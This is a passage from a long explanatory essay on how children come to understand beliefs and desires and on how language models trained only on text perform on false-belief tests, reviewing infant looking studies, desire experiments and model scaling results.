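ManyBabies 2, a consortium that includes researchers from both sides of the dispute, set out to build a better test from scratch. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months, from 37 laboratories, and 703 adults.

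In the videos, a bear chases a mouse through a tunnel that forks towards two boxes. The mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. In the "knowledge" version, the bear sees the mouse switch boxes. In the "ignorance" version, the bear is behind a door and misses everything. The bear then enters the tunnel, and an eye tracker records which exit the viewer looks at. Viewers who keep track of what the bear knows should look more at the exit on the mouse's side in the "knowledge" version than in the "ignorance" version.

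The adults did this. The full analysis in Zimmer's *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (2025) implies that about 58% of the time they spent looking at the exits went to the mouse's side when the bear knew, and 38% when it didn't. An ignorant bear should be equally likely to go either way, so the adults seem to have expected ignorance to lead to a mistake, much like the children who fail true-belief tasks. The toddlers did the opposite, spending about 56% of that time on the mouse's side when the bear knew and 66% when it didn't.

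Nobody has a good explanation for this. The researchers suggest that, because the videos differ slightly in timing, toddlers may have been more likely to forget the mouse's earlier hiding place in the ignorance version. The study didn't test false beliefs. The consortium first wanted to show that the method could detect something simpler, and with toddlers it couldn't. The result is therefore better evidence about the method than about what toddlers understand, but it leaves the looking studies as weak evidence that children grasp false beliefs without language.

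### Deaf infants

If the positive findings do hold up, the two-system compromise is one way to save the idea that language builds the ability. In this account, infants track beliefs in a simple way and need language only for the fuller understanding that comes later. If so, late signers should do badly on stories like Maxi's but well on looking tests. In 2011, Tager-Flusberg expected this result from the Nicaraguan adults, but nobody had yet tested for it.

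Meristo and colleagues tested deaf children in this way and found the opposite. They showed a wordless film of a cat chasing a mouse through a forked tunnel to ten deaf infants with hearing parents and ten hearing infants. Both groups averaged 23 months old. When the cat had a false belief about where the mouse was, all ten hearing infants looked first towards where it would wrongly search, and none of the deaf infants did. When the cat had a true belief, eight of the ten infants in each group looked first at the right place. In a later study, nine deaf children of deaf parents, averaging about four years old, did about as well as hearing children, while 13 deaf children with cochlear implants and hearing parents performed at chance.

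If this is right, a lack of early communication affects even simple, wordless belief tracking. It would also count against the complement-clause hypothesis. Children only start to use complement clauses between the ages of two and three, so the hearing infants can't have got their advantage at 23 months by mastering them. They would more likely have got it from simpler talk or from overhearing other people.

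The result, ten out of ten against none out of ten, looks too good for a method that has so often failed with much larger groups of hearing toddlers. All the looking studies of deaf children come from the same group of researchers, and the samples are very small. Another of their studies found that children with implants, aged about four to eight, did better than chance on spoken false-belief tasks but not on the looking test. That is hard to explain if the looking test measures the earlier and easier ability.

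Language may therefore still build an ability that later works without language, mainly because the infant evidence against this idea is weak. The practice account is also still possible. The obvious next step is to compare large groups of deaf toddlers with and without signing parents, but researchers first need to find a looking test that works reliably on hearing toddlers.

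## How children come to understand desires and preferences

Most of the evidence so far concerns beliefs, but an AI system that learns people's values has to work out what they want. Children probably come to understand desires differently from beliefs, so the evidence on belief may not carry over. They seem to realise that other people want different things before most of them can say "want", and at least two years before they pass false-belief tasks.

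### Broccoli and crackers

The best-known evidence comes from *Early Reasoning About Desires* (Repacholi and Gopnik, 1997), which studied 81 children aged about 14 months and 78 aged about 18 months. Each child tried Goldfish crackers and raw broccoli, and 93% preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both foods and pretended to enjoy one ("Mmm!") and to be disgusted by the other ("Eww!"). She then held out her hand midway between the two bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

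For half the children, the experimenter liked the crackers, so a child could give her the right food just by assuming that everyone likes crackers. For the other half, she liked the broccoli. Among the children in that second group who gave her anything, 69% of the 18-month-olds gave her broccoli, compared with about 13% of the 14-month-olds.

Many children gave her nothing, including 68% of all the 14-month-olds and 30% of the 18-month-olds. The broccoli result therefore rests on 26 of the older children, 18 of whom got it right, and eight of the younger ones, one of whom did. If the 26 had been guessing, they would have done at least this well about 4% of the time. Of those 26, 11 of the 12 children past 18¼ months got it right, but only half of the slightly younger ones did.

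Repacholi and Gopnik argue that the 18-month-olds weren't just trying to see the experimenter's happy face again, because the 14-month-olds should then have done the same, and the children found her disgust funnier anyway. They acknowledge that it is harder to rule out the possibility that children understand tastes in food before they understand desires in general.

Much of the support for this finding comes from other tasks rather than from repeats of this one. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) note that many experiments suggest children come to understand subjective desires between the ages of one and two, though they call the overall evidence conflicting. In *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021) asked parents whether their child understood that other people might, for example, like broccoli even if the child didn't. The answers gave a later estimate,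 with half of children understanding this by 28–29 months. Parents may overlook an ability that shows up only in a carefully arranged game, but a result that depends on 26 toddlers needs a direct replication on roughly the scale of the ManyBabies study.

According to their parents, about 80% of the 18-month-olds did not yet say "want" or any other word for desire. Those who did performed no better at the task, and neither did children who knew more words for feelings and other inner states. But only about 16 of the 78 children said a word for desire, so the study could easily have missed a modest advantage. The parents also reported only what their children said, and children usually understand many words before they say them.

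### Wanting before thinking

In 2004, Henry Wellman and David Liu gave preschoolers a series of tasks about different mental states. In the easiest, the child predicts what someone whose preference differs from her own will choose. *Language as a Window to the Mind* describes a similar task. A child who prefers ice cream to tomato hears that a boy dislikes ice cream but likes tomato, and has to say which he will pick.

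According to Hoicka and colleagues, American and Australian children generally pass tests of understanding minds in the same order. They understand that people can have different desires, then that people can have different beliefs, then that someone may not know a fact, then that beliefs can be false, and finally complex emotions, such as hidden ones. Children in China, Iran and Turkey tend to understand differences in knowledge before differences in belief.

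Children find desires easier to reason about than false beliefs, and also easier than beliefs that differ from their own. The second gap is more informative because it suggests that desires aren't easier only because false-belief tasks tempt children to answer with the truth. In a different-beliefs task, a child might guess that a lost cat is in the garage and then hear that a girl thinks it is in the bushes. Nobody tells the child where the cat is, so the child has no known fact to hold back when predicting where the girl will look. But both the desire and different-belief tasks tell children what the other person likes or thinks. Passing the desire task therefore shows that children can use a preference to predict a choice, not that they can work out the preference themselves.

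Children's everyday talk develops in a similar order. In transcripts of children's speech, Wellman and Karen Bartsch found that children begin to use *want* to refer to an inner state at about 18 months. According to Repacholi and Gopnik's summary of the findings, two-year-olds talk about different people wanting different things, but children are about 30 months old before they say that one person wants something and another doesn't want it. Talk that clearly refers to beliefs comes later, at around three.

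The order in which children use the words is weaker evidence than it looks. A toddler who says "want juice" may only be asking for juice, just as a parent who says "I think it's bedtime" is not describing a belief. Children also hear much more about wanting. Huang, White and colleagues, in *Syntactic bootstrapping attitude verbs despite impoverished morphosyntax*, examined five collections of speech that Mandarin-speaking children heard. The main verb for "want", *yao*, appeared with a clause or verb phrase after it 1,925 times. Three verbs for "feel", "think" and "falsely think" did so only 102 times between them. (Another verb, *xiang*, appeared 642 times, but it can mean either "think" or "want".)

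Adults have good reason to mention desires more than beliefs. When someone asks why a woman opened a window, "she wanted some air" is a good answer. It leaves out her belief that opening windows lets air in, because everyone shares that belief. Children may learn about desires first partly because desires explain more of what people do.

### The grammar of wanting

In "Anna wanted him to play in the garden", what Anna wanted can't be true or false, but in "Anna thought he was playing in the garden", what she thought is false if he was asleep. Three-year-olds make mistakes with the second kind of clause but not the first. De Villiers and de Villiers describe this with verbs of speaking. If Anna *told* a boy to play in the garden but he went to sleep instead, three-year-olds who are asked what she told him to do correctly answer that she told him to play. If Anna *said* he was playing but he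 was asleep, three-year-olds who are asked what she said he was doing wrongly answer "sleeping".

This fits the complement-clause hypothesis, since children have trouble only with clauses that can be false. But the difficulty may have more to do with meaning than with grammar. Philosophers say that beliefs and desires have different directions of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, and is mistaken if it doesn't. With a desire, it is the world that is supposed to change, so a mismatch means only that someone hasn't got what they want. A child can therefore understand an unfulfilled desire without keeping track of a second version of the facts.

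Perner and colleagues' 2003 study of German children suggests that meaning matters more than grammatical form, since the children understood sentences about wanting much earlier than sentences about thinking, even though both had the same kind of clause. Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022), in *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs*, add that children who speak German and English come to understand desires, and minds in general, at very similar ages. If the form of the clause after *want* shaped the concept, we might expect those ages to differ.

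Perner has since argued with the philosopher Johannes Roessler that young children don't really understand desires in these tests. On their account, children under about four explain actions by what is good to do rather than by what a person wants. Children can succeed in the broccoli game by thinking that broccoli is good for adults and crackers are good for children, much as rotten meat is good for hyenas. They think children start to understand desires as one person's point of view at the same time as they start to understand false beliefs.

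To test this, Schünemann and colleagues included desires that were clearly bad. They tested 61 German-speaking children aged two and a half to almost five. A puppet called Tom told the child what Monkey should do with something Frog had made. Sometimes the wish was neutral, such as hanging a necklace on a stand, and sometimes wicked, such as tearing up a painting. Monkey always did something else, out of Tom's sight. The experimenter then asked what Tom had wanted, using the German "want that" construction. The children also did two standard false-belief tasks.

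These are the numbers who answered every usable question of each type correctly:

| What the child had to report or predict | Younger half | Older half |
|---|---|---|
| A wicked wish | 21 of 31 | 21 of 29 |
| A neutral wish | 14 of 30 | 18 of 29 |
| An action based on a false belief | 6 of 31 | 22 of 30 |

The younger children did far better with wicked wishes than with false beliefs, although on Perner and Roessler's account they should have done equally badly with both. After controlling for age, the researchers also found no sign that children who understood false beliefs were better at reporting either kind of wish.

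Repeating what Tom had said probably doesn't explain the children's success, because the same strategy would work for questions about what a puppet believed, which children of this age usually get wrong. Tom also said only what Monkey "should" do, so the children had to work out that he wanted it. Oddly, wicked wishes were easier than neutral ones, perhaps because tearing up a frog's painting is more memorable than hanging up a necklace. If so, the test partly measures memory.

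Other studies of conflicting desires have had mixed results. Young children have often struggled in competitive games, where one player's success means another's failure. They also tend to say that someone who wanted to push a child off a swing, and did, will feel bad afterwards. But these tasks are more complicated. A child may understand that a bully wants to push someone and still not work out how the bully will feel after doing it. Three-year-olds do better when the questions are simpler, and *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* supports an early understanding of *want* even when people's desires conflict. The case against Perner and Roessler seems fairly strong, but not settled.

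### Inferring preferences from choices

Being able to report a stated wish is of limited use for value learning, because people leave most of their preferences unstated. Infants seem to learn something about these unstated preferences from what people do. In an experiment by Amanda Woodward, infants repeatedly saw someone reach for one of two toys. When the toys swapped places, nine-month-olds looked longer if the hand went to the other toy than if it went to the same toy in its new place. Five-month-olds showed a weaker version of the effect. The infants did not react this way to a mechanical grasping device. This is another looking-time study, so the doubts about infant research on beliefs call for caution here too.

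A single reach doesn't show whether someone likes a toy or just took what was nearest. In 2010 Tamar Kushnir, Fei Xu and Henry Wellman tested whether children infer a preference from choices that differ from what chance would produce. Preschoolers saw a puppet take five toys of one kind from a box in which that kind made up all, half or only 18% of the toys. The children were more likely to conclude that the puppet liked that kind of toy when it was rare in the box. Twenty-month-olds also took account of what was in the box when an adult chose the toys.

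*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas et al., 2014) explains such inferences with a model that economists use to estimate what shoppers value. The model assumes that the more someone likes an option, the more likely they are to choose it, though they may not always do so. An observer can then compare how probable the person's choices would be if they had a preference with how probable they would be if they didn't.

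Suppose 18% of the toys in a box are ducks and the rest are frogs, and someone takes out five ducks in a row, putting each one back before taking the next. A person with no preference is equally likely to take any toy, so the probability of five ducks is 0.18⁵, or about 1 in 5,300. Now suppose a person who likes ducks is ten times as likely to take any given duck as any given frog. Their chance of taking a duck each time is (10 × 18) ÷ (10 × 18 + 82), or about 69%, so the probability of five in a row is about 15%.

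| Share of ducks in the box | Five ducks, no preference | Five ducks, likes ducks | How many times more likely with the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.02% | 15% | About 800 |
| 50% | 3% | 62% | About 20 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The person takes five ducks in all three cases. This is very strong evidence that they like ducks if the box holds mostly frogs, but no evidence of what they like if it holds only ducks.

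The model also suggests an explanation for the change between 14 and 18 months. The simplest assumption is that everyone likes the same things, and an infant who has seen few people disagree has little reason to assume otherwise. Repacholi and Gopnik had proposed something similar. Toddlers often find that their parents have misunderstood what they want, or have understood and said no. Around this age they also start to provoke such conflicts on purpose, perhaps partly to see what happens.

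A child can infer preferences this way without hearing any sentences about wanting, but has to assume that the puppet knows what it is choosing. That assumption fails in the case of Ben and his anchovies.

### What language adds

Even if children don't need language to understand simple desires, it may help them understand desires sooner or better. In 2006 Mele Taumoepeau and Ted Ruffman reported that children whose mothers talked more about desires when the children were 15 months old used more mental-state words at 24 months and did better on tests of understanding emotions. The link remained after the researchers controlled for other likely explanations, and it was most consistent for talk about what the child wanted rather than what other people wanted. This makes sense, since a child who hears "you want the ball" can connect the words with something she feels. But the correlation could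 still reflect genes that mothers and children share, and the study tested children's understanding of emotions, not of desires.

Language has a clearer role in helping children learn which verb means what. Children can't see wants or thoughts, but the grammar around a verb gives clues to its meaning. The linguists Valentine Hacquard and Jeffrey Lidz propose that children notice that the clause after a belief verb looks like an ordinary statement. In English, "Mary will leave" can follow *think* and also stand alone, but "Mary to leave", which can follow *want*, can't stand alone. Spanish uses different verb forms after the two kinds of verb. In German, *want* and *think* can take the same kind of clause, but only *think* also allows a clause with the word order of an ordinary statement. Linguists call learning a word's meaning from its grammar syntactic bootstrapping.

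In *Hope for Syntactic Bootstrapping*, Harrigan, Hacquard and Lidz tested whether children use the kind of clause that follows a verb to work out what the verb means. They chose *hope*, which combines wanting something with believing it possible. Children hear it much less often than *want* or *think*, and it can take two kinds of clause, as in "hopes that it's red" or "hopes to get a red one". Children interpreted the verb differently depending on which kind followed it.

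White, Hacquard and Lidz built a computer model of this kind of learning, which Huang and colleagues later extended. For each verb, the model estimates the probabilities that it has a belief meaning and that it has a desire meaning. It also estimates how often each meaning goes with particular grammatical features, such as a clause with its own subject. Suppose that a verb has a 60% chance of being a belief verb, that it shows this meaning in 80% of its uses, and that belief meanings go with a subject 30% of the time. The chance that the belief meaning produces a subject in the clause is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 14.4%. The model combines the chances from all the meanings. As it processes more sentences, it adjusts its estimates to make the observed grammar more probable.

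The model started by giving every verb a 50% chance of expressing belief and a 50% chance of expressing desire. In English, it came to classify *think* and *know* as belief verbs and *want* and *like* as desire verbs. For several verbs, the two probabilities had diverged after about 10,000 sentences, roughly what a child hears in two weeks. The model did less well with *say* and *remember*, partly because some of the grammatical information was sparse or wrong.

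Mandarin is a harder test because it has no tense endings and speakers often leave out the subject, so the clause in "I know eat fruit" can look just like the one in "I love eat fruit". But in the speech that Huang and colleagues examined, 57% of ordinary statements had a subject, as did 51% of clauses after belief verbs but only 5% of clauses after desire verbs. The model used patterns like this to classify the most common Mandarin verbs correctly.

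It managed this only after the researchers added a bias against giving a verb both meanings. Without the bias, it treated both *yao* ("want") and *shuo* ("say") as something like *hope*. Children may have a similar bias, or they may not need one because they can use clues that transcripts leave out, such as tone of voice. Huang and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept, since it doesn't show that Mandarin-speaking children learn the verbs this way.

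The model also starts with a lot of help. The researchers built in the assumptions that statements express beliefs and that requests express desires. Without them, the model could still have sorted the verbs into two groups, but it would have had no way of telling which group was about wanting. The results therefore show how a child who already understands wanting could find the word for it, not how grammar could give her the concept. (A learner with only text would have to find the connection somewhere else in the text.)

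Children can probably learn the concept of desire from what people reach for, what they refuse and how they react to what they get. There is good evidence that they don't need complement clauses to learn it, because toddlers succeed at tasks about desires before they use such clauses, and German children understand *want* early even when it takes one. It is less clear whether they could learn it without any language, since the toddlers in these studies had spent their lives hearing people talk about what they wanted.

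The desires that children understand this early are also simple ones, mostly for objects that everyone can see. According to Repacholi and Gopnik, children don't understand until about three or four how beliefs connect desires with actions, or how being full changes what someone wants to eat. A child also needs to understand false beliefs to realise that Ben reached for the anchovies because he wanted tuna, and language does seem to help children understand these.

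## What text training alone achieves on false-belief tests

Base models are trained only on text, so testing them can show how much language could teach by itself. If a base model answers false-belief questions as well as people do, text contains enough information to produce those answers, and a learner could pass the test without an inborn concept of belief or any experience of dealing with people.

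If a text predictor passed a false-belief test, that would not show that children learn the same way, and a sceptic could argue that the test must not require reasoning about beliefs.

### Sean and the book

*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used 12 false-belief stories written for the study, so they could not have been in the tested model's training data. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and takes a sweater from a basket. Anna then moves the book to the basket, either while Sean watches or while he is in the kitchen. Later, Sean wants his book again, and the passage stops partway through a sentence, either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the".

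Each of the 12 stories comes in 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages. The versions differ in four things, each of which can vary in two ways: whether Sean sees the book being moved, how the last sentence begins, which place the story mentions first, and which it mentions last. A model that always names the book's real location gets exactly half of the passages right, and so does one that always names the place mentioned last.

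A base model gives a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers don't have to ask it a question. They compare the probabilities of the two places by calculating the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the first place's probability divided by the second's. Positive log-odds mean that the model favours the box, where Sean left the book, and negative log-odds mean that it favours the basket. Here is an example with invented probabilities:

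| Version | "box" | "basket" | Log-odds | Counts as | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sean was in the kitchen | 30% | 20% | ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.41 | box | Right |
| Sean watched the move | 22% | 20% | ln(0.22 ÷ 0.20) = 0.10 | box | Wrong |

The remaining probability goes to other words, such as "shelf", and the scoring ignores it.

This imaginary model gets one answer out of two, which is no better than guessing. But its log-odds fell when Sean saw the move, as they should have. If they do this consistently across the 12 stories, the researchers call the model sensitive to what the character knows. A model can be sensitive without being accurate, just as bathroom scales that read five kilos too heavy still show when you have lost weight.

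Trott and colleagues first tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on the passages, and it scored 74.5%. OpenAI had also trained that version to follow instructions, so this wasn't quite a test of text training alone. When the researchers let the models produce the next word freely, the same version got 73.4% right and the largest base version got 60.4%.

### Forty-one models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, repeated the test on 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. Twenty were base models and 21 had also learned to follow instructions. Fourteen of the 41 were sensitive to what the character knew, and all 14 shifted in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%. The best score was again 74.5%, and this time a base model reached it, the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers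 that store what a model has learned.)

Text training alone can produce about three right answers in four. OLMo 2's last phase of text training did include some material designed to teach models to follow instructions, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who gave the same 192 passages to OLMo 2 and other models, found no clear change in its scores over that phase. They also searched OLMo 2's published training data for the passages and found links to the study's web pages, but the copies of those pages in the data didn't contain the stories.

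The average of 56.4% is less informative than the best score, because it depends on which models the researchers included, and many were small. The count of 14 may also be too low, because a model had to show the effect reliably over only 12 stories, and the researchers used a stricter threshold to account for running 41 tests. When they separately tested seven larger models, all were sensitive, with accuracies between 57.8% and 73.4%.

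The adults in the original study, who each read one passage online and filled in the last word, got 82.7% right. The study recruited 1,156 people but kept only 613, mostly because 513 answered incorrectly when asked where the object had been at the start and end of the story. Three-quarters of those wrong answers named neither place, so many of these people probably weren't reading carefully and it was reasonable to exclude them. But GPT-3 got at least one of the same check questions wrong on 14% of items, and those items still count toward its score. If we include everyone who completed the sentence with one of the two places, human accuracy falls to 73.1%, slightly below the best models. I still trust 82.7% more as a measure of what attentive adults can do, but the gap between people and models is less certain than the headline figures suggest.

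### Do the models' probabilities explain people's answers?

Because two test-takers can get similar scores and still make quite different mistakes, Trott and colleagues also asked whether a language model's probabilities can account for how people's answers change when Sean sees the book move.

Suppose we want to predict whether a participant wrote "box" or "basket" from the language model's log-odds for the passage she read, how the passage's last sentence began, and which of the two places the passage mentioned first. If the log-odds captured everything about Sean's knowledge that affected people's answers, adding whether Sean saw the move wouldn't improve our predictions.

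The extra fact helped a lot for all 41 models. On this test, a value of about 4 would be enough to show that it helps, and the values ranged from 124 to 195. The seven larger models failed in the same way GPT-3 had.

One reason is that people's answers shifted far more than any model's when the character's knowledge changed. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the analysis can scale up a model's log-odds, so a model whose log-odds shifted only slightly, but always at the right moments, could have passed. The models failed because their log-odds also varied a great deal for reasons that had little to do with people's answers. Even for the best model on this measure, an instruction-tuned OLMo 2, the log-odds explained only 26% of the variation in people's answers across passages.

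For some models, the log-odds slightly improved the predictions even when the analysis already included what Sean had seen. These models seem to have learned something about which passages confuse people, and larger models did better at this.

Trott and colleagues conclude that people may rely on something beyond the statistics of language, such as physical experience, social interaction or inborn abilities. That may be right, but their result shows only that the patterns learned by the models they tested aren't enough. Those models are now well behind the best available, and a better one might extract more from the same text. This is hard to check with the leading commercial models because outsiders don't know exactly what went into their training.

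### What size adds

Across the 41 models, accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither instruction tuning nor the amount of training text had a clear effect once the researchers controlled for size. If the trend continued, a model ten times the size of the best one would match the human score, but it may not continue that far. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 beat the 32-billion version, and none of the models with around 70 billion parameters beat the 13-billion one or GPT-3.

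Overall accuracy also hides a large change in the kind of mistakes that models make. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report scores for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of the main phase of text training. Averaged over the two ways of ending the passage, they come to:

| Parameters | False belief | True belief | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 27% | 76% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 30% | 84% | 57% |
| 13 billion | 74% | 54% | 64% |
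| 32 billion | 91% | 55% | 73% |

The two smaller models usually name the place where the object really is, whatever the character saw. Three-year-olds make the same mistake with Maxi's chocolate. The two larger models do much better when the character has a false belief, but they also tend to name the old place when the character watched the move, mostly when the passage ends with "thinks". The largest model's 73% therefore combines an excellent score when the character has a false belief with a score little better than guessing when the character watched the move.

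(The 13-billion model scores 64% here and 74.5% in the study of 41 models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested it at an earlier point in training, and they corrected for the chance that a word such as "box" was only the beginning of a longer word. Neither difference sounds important, but together they may have cost the model ten points, which is more than the gap between the best models and people.)

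### When the ability appears in training

Some developers publish copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can give each copy the same test, a bit like testing a child every few months. Unlike a child, the model can't get tired or learn from the test.

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) did this with three sizes of OLMo 2 and four of Pythia, an older family of base models. The Pythia models had trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the OLMo 2 models on 4 to 5 trillion.

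All four Pythia models stayed at chance, including one with 12 billion parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, also did not improve, although it trained on more than ten times as much text as any Pythia model. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and they did so late in the main phase of training. Rivière and colleagues conclude that neither a large model nor a large amount of text is enough on its own.

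The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model performed at chance overall. Averaged over its training, it got 64% of the true-belief passages right and 34% of the false-belief ones, so it named the object's real location about two-thirds of the time, whether or not the character had seen it move there.

This is decent but not conclusive evidence, because it comes from only seven models in two families. Pythia and OLMo 2 differ in more than the amount of text, since their developers also chose different text and trained the models differently. The comparison within OLMo 2 is more convincing because the two larger models made most of their gains late in a single phase of training, after training on far more text than Pythia had.

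During training, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could generally report where the object was at the start and end of a story before it did well on the questions about belief. This order makes sense, since it is hard to work out that Sean is wrong about the book without knowing where the book is.

Grammar came much earlier in training, though the exact gap is uncertain. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested OLMo 2 with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which a model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The model scored above 80% after 0.05% of its training text, but needed 12.5% to do better than chance on the false-belief passages. The paper describes this as about 25 times as long, but the two percentages differ by a factor of 250. Its appendix gives looser limits of under 25 billion tokens for grammar and at least 300 billion for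 stable above-chance scores on belief, which imply a factor of at least 12.

This result counts against the idea that general skill with grammar is enough to produce an understanding of belief. It is weaker evidence about the complement-clause hypothesis, because BLiMP covers 67 kinds of grammatical contrast but isn't designed to test whether a model understands that "she said it was a bug" can be true when the object is a leaf. Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving the saved copies a test like the children's memory-for-complements test and checking whether scores on it rise shortly before false-belief scores do.

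The false-belief scores also fluctuated much more than the grammar scores, which stayed high once they had risen, so it is hard to say when the ability appeared. The two studies differ somewhat on the timing. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found above-chance scores after an eighth of the text, while Rivière and colleagues found that most of the improvement came later.

### How much language a child hears

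*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) lists three estimates of how many words children hear by age five, ranging from 6 million to 60 million. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) gives about 19 million by age four, based on 13,000 words a day.

Developers count tokens, and in English a token is about three-quarters of a word on average. The following comparison uses that rule of thumb, and assumes that the percentages for grammar and belief refer to the 7-billion OLMo 2 model, which trained on 3.9 trillion tokens:

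| Point in training | Approximate words of text | Compared with a five-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) does well on grammar | 1.5 billion | 25 to 250 times as much |
| The same model beats chance on belief | 370 billion | 6,000 to 60,000 times |
| OLMo 2 (13 billion) ends its main training | 3.8 trillion | 60,000 to 600,000 times |

Many children pass false-belief tasks at four or five. A model that has only just begun to beat chance on these tasks has trained on at least 6,000 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard, so no child learns to pass them from language in the way that these models do.

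The quality of what children hear doesn't seem to explain the difference. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) trained models on 29 million words of speech to children and found that this speech was not uniquely valuable as training data. They concluded that children learn from language far more efficiently than current models do.

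*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) reports that children also learn words more efficiently as they grow. Frank used repeated vocabulary reports from the parents of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese to estimate κ (kappa), which describes how quickly experience turns into vocabulary. The odds that a child says a particular word are proportional to her age raised to the power κ. If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when her age doubled. The estimates were between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by 2^10.6, or about 1,550.

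A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child can pick up "ibex" after a handful of mentions on a trip to the zoo. Small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children showed no such improvement, and their κ stayed around 1.

This research is about vocabulary, and parents may report what their children say more reliably than what they understand. But it suggests that children bring more to each sentence as they grow, including faster processing, better memory and a better sense of what the speaker probably means. This last ability makes it harder to measure what language contributes to understanding minds, because understanding minds may itself help children learn so much from so little language.

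Brain size may also help children. Trott and colleagues note that an adult's neocortex has about 850 times as many synapses, the connections between nerve cells, as GPT-3 has parameters, though they admit the comparison is loose. If larger learners need less text, part of the gap could come from brain size rather than anything specifically social. The models with 7 and 13 billion parameters may have needed so much text partly because they were small.

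One obvious experiment is to give the false-belief passages to models trained on only as much language as a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for models trained on limited text, allows at most 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes this as a rounded-up estimate of what children hear by age 12. Given how OLMo 2 and Pythia developed, an ordinary model trained on so little text would almost certainly fail. It would be more interesting to find a change to the model or its training that lets it pass.

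### Taking sentences out of the text

None of these studies shows which kind of language matters. OLMo 2's training text contained mental-state verbs, complement clauses, arguments and stories about mistaken people, and the model could have learned what it did from any of them.

Hu and colleagues describe a more direct test, which is to train models on text with and without words such as *know* and *believe*, then compare their understanding of minds. Researchers could do the same with complement clauses, or with stories like Maxi's. Nobody appears to have published any of these experiments. This is a serious gap, because they would be the closest equivalent to the training studies with children, and the experimenter would control everything the learner had read.

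The method already works for grammar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) removed particular constructions from the training text and found that models could generalise to them from indirect evidence. Yang and colleagues did something similar with amounts of text similar to what a child hears. They removed sentences like "The boy said the girl likes herself", which directly show that "herself" refers to the nearer person, and did the same for other constructions that children seem to learn from very few examples. Models of the same general type as today's chatbots still did better than chance on all of these constructions. With 50 million words of training text, their average score was 69% without the direct examples and 67% with them.

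Belief might work the same way. If we removed every *think* and *believe*, the text would still be full of people who search in the wrong place, fall for tricks and look astonished when they open the box. If a model trained on such text learned to predict Sean's mistake, that would show that a learner can do so without mental-state verbs. If removing complement clauses harmed belief scores more than other abilities, as the complement-clause hypothesis predicts, that would be the best evidence so far that learners get something from these clauses that they don't get from other language, at least when they have only text.

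The experiment would be harder than the ones on grammar. *Think* and *know* are so common that removing the sentences that contain them would also remove a lot of conversation and fiction, so the comparison model would have to lose just as much text of a similar kind. The test would need changing too, since a model that has never seen the word "thinks" can't fairly complete "Sean thinks the book is in the". (The version with "goes to get the book" would still work.)

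Cost is probably the biggest obstacle to a proper experiment. Small models trained on little text are cheap, but they already fail the false-belief passages, so removing sentences from their training text can't make them noticeably worse. The smallest model that clearly improved in Rivière and colleagues' study had 7 billion parameters and needed hundreds of billions of words, and the experiment would have to train several such models from scratch.

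Researchers could also copy the training studies more closely, which would take less compute. They could start with a version of OLMo 2 saved just before it begins to beat chance, then continue training one copy on text full of false complement clauses, a second on relative clauses, and a third on stories that describe the same mistakes in simple sentences. This could show whether complement clauses help more than the alternatives, but not whether they are necessary, because all three copies would already have been trained on billions of them.

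## Whether models track beliefs or react to wording

In one story, Anna moves Sean's book out of the box while he is in the kitchen. A reader who keeps track of Sean's beliefs will complete both "Sean thinks the book is in the" and "Sean goes to get the book from the" with "box". Many language models respond differently to the two endings.

### The effect of "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found this pattern across 17 open-weight models. It is easy to see in the 13-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 2. When the character had missed the move, the model got 54% of the "goes to get" passages right and 94% of the "thinks" passages. When the character had watched the move, it got 90% of the "goes to get" passages right and only 19% of the "thinks" passages. (One sentence in the paper has the effect on false beliefs backwards, but the paper's figures are clear.)

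The word seems to help with false beliefs and hurt with true ones, but both results come from the same change. With "thinks", the model names the object's old place more often, whatever the character saw. This is easier to see if we convert the accuracy figures into how often each size of OLMo 2 names the old place:

| Parameters | "Goes", missed the move | "Goes", saw the move | "Thinks", missed the move | "Thinks", saw the move |
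|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

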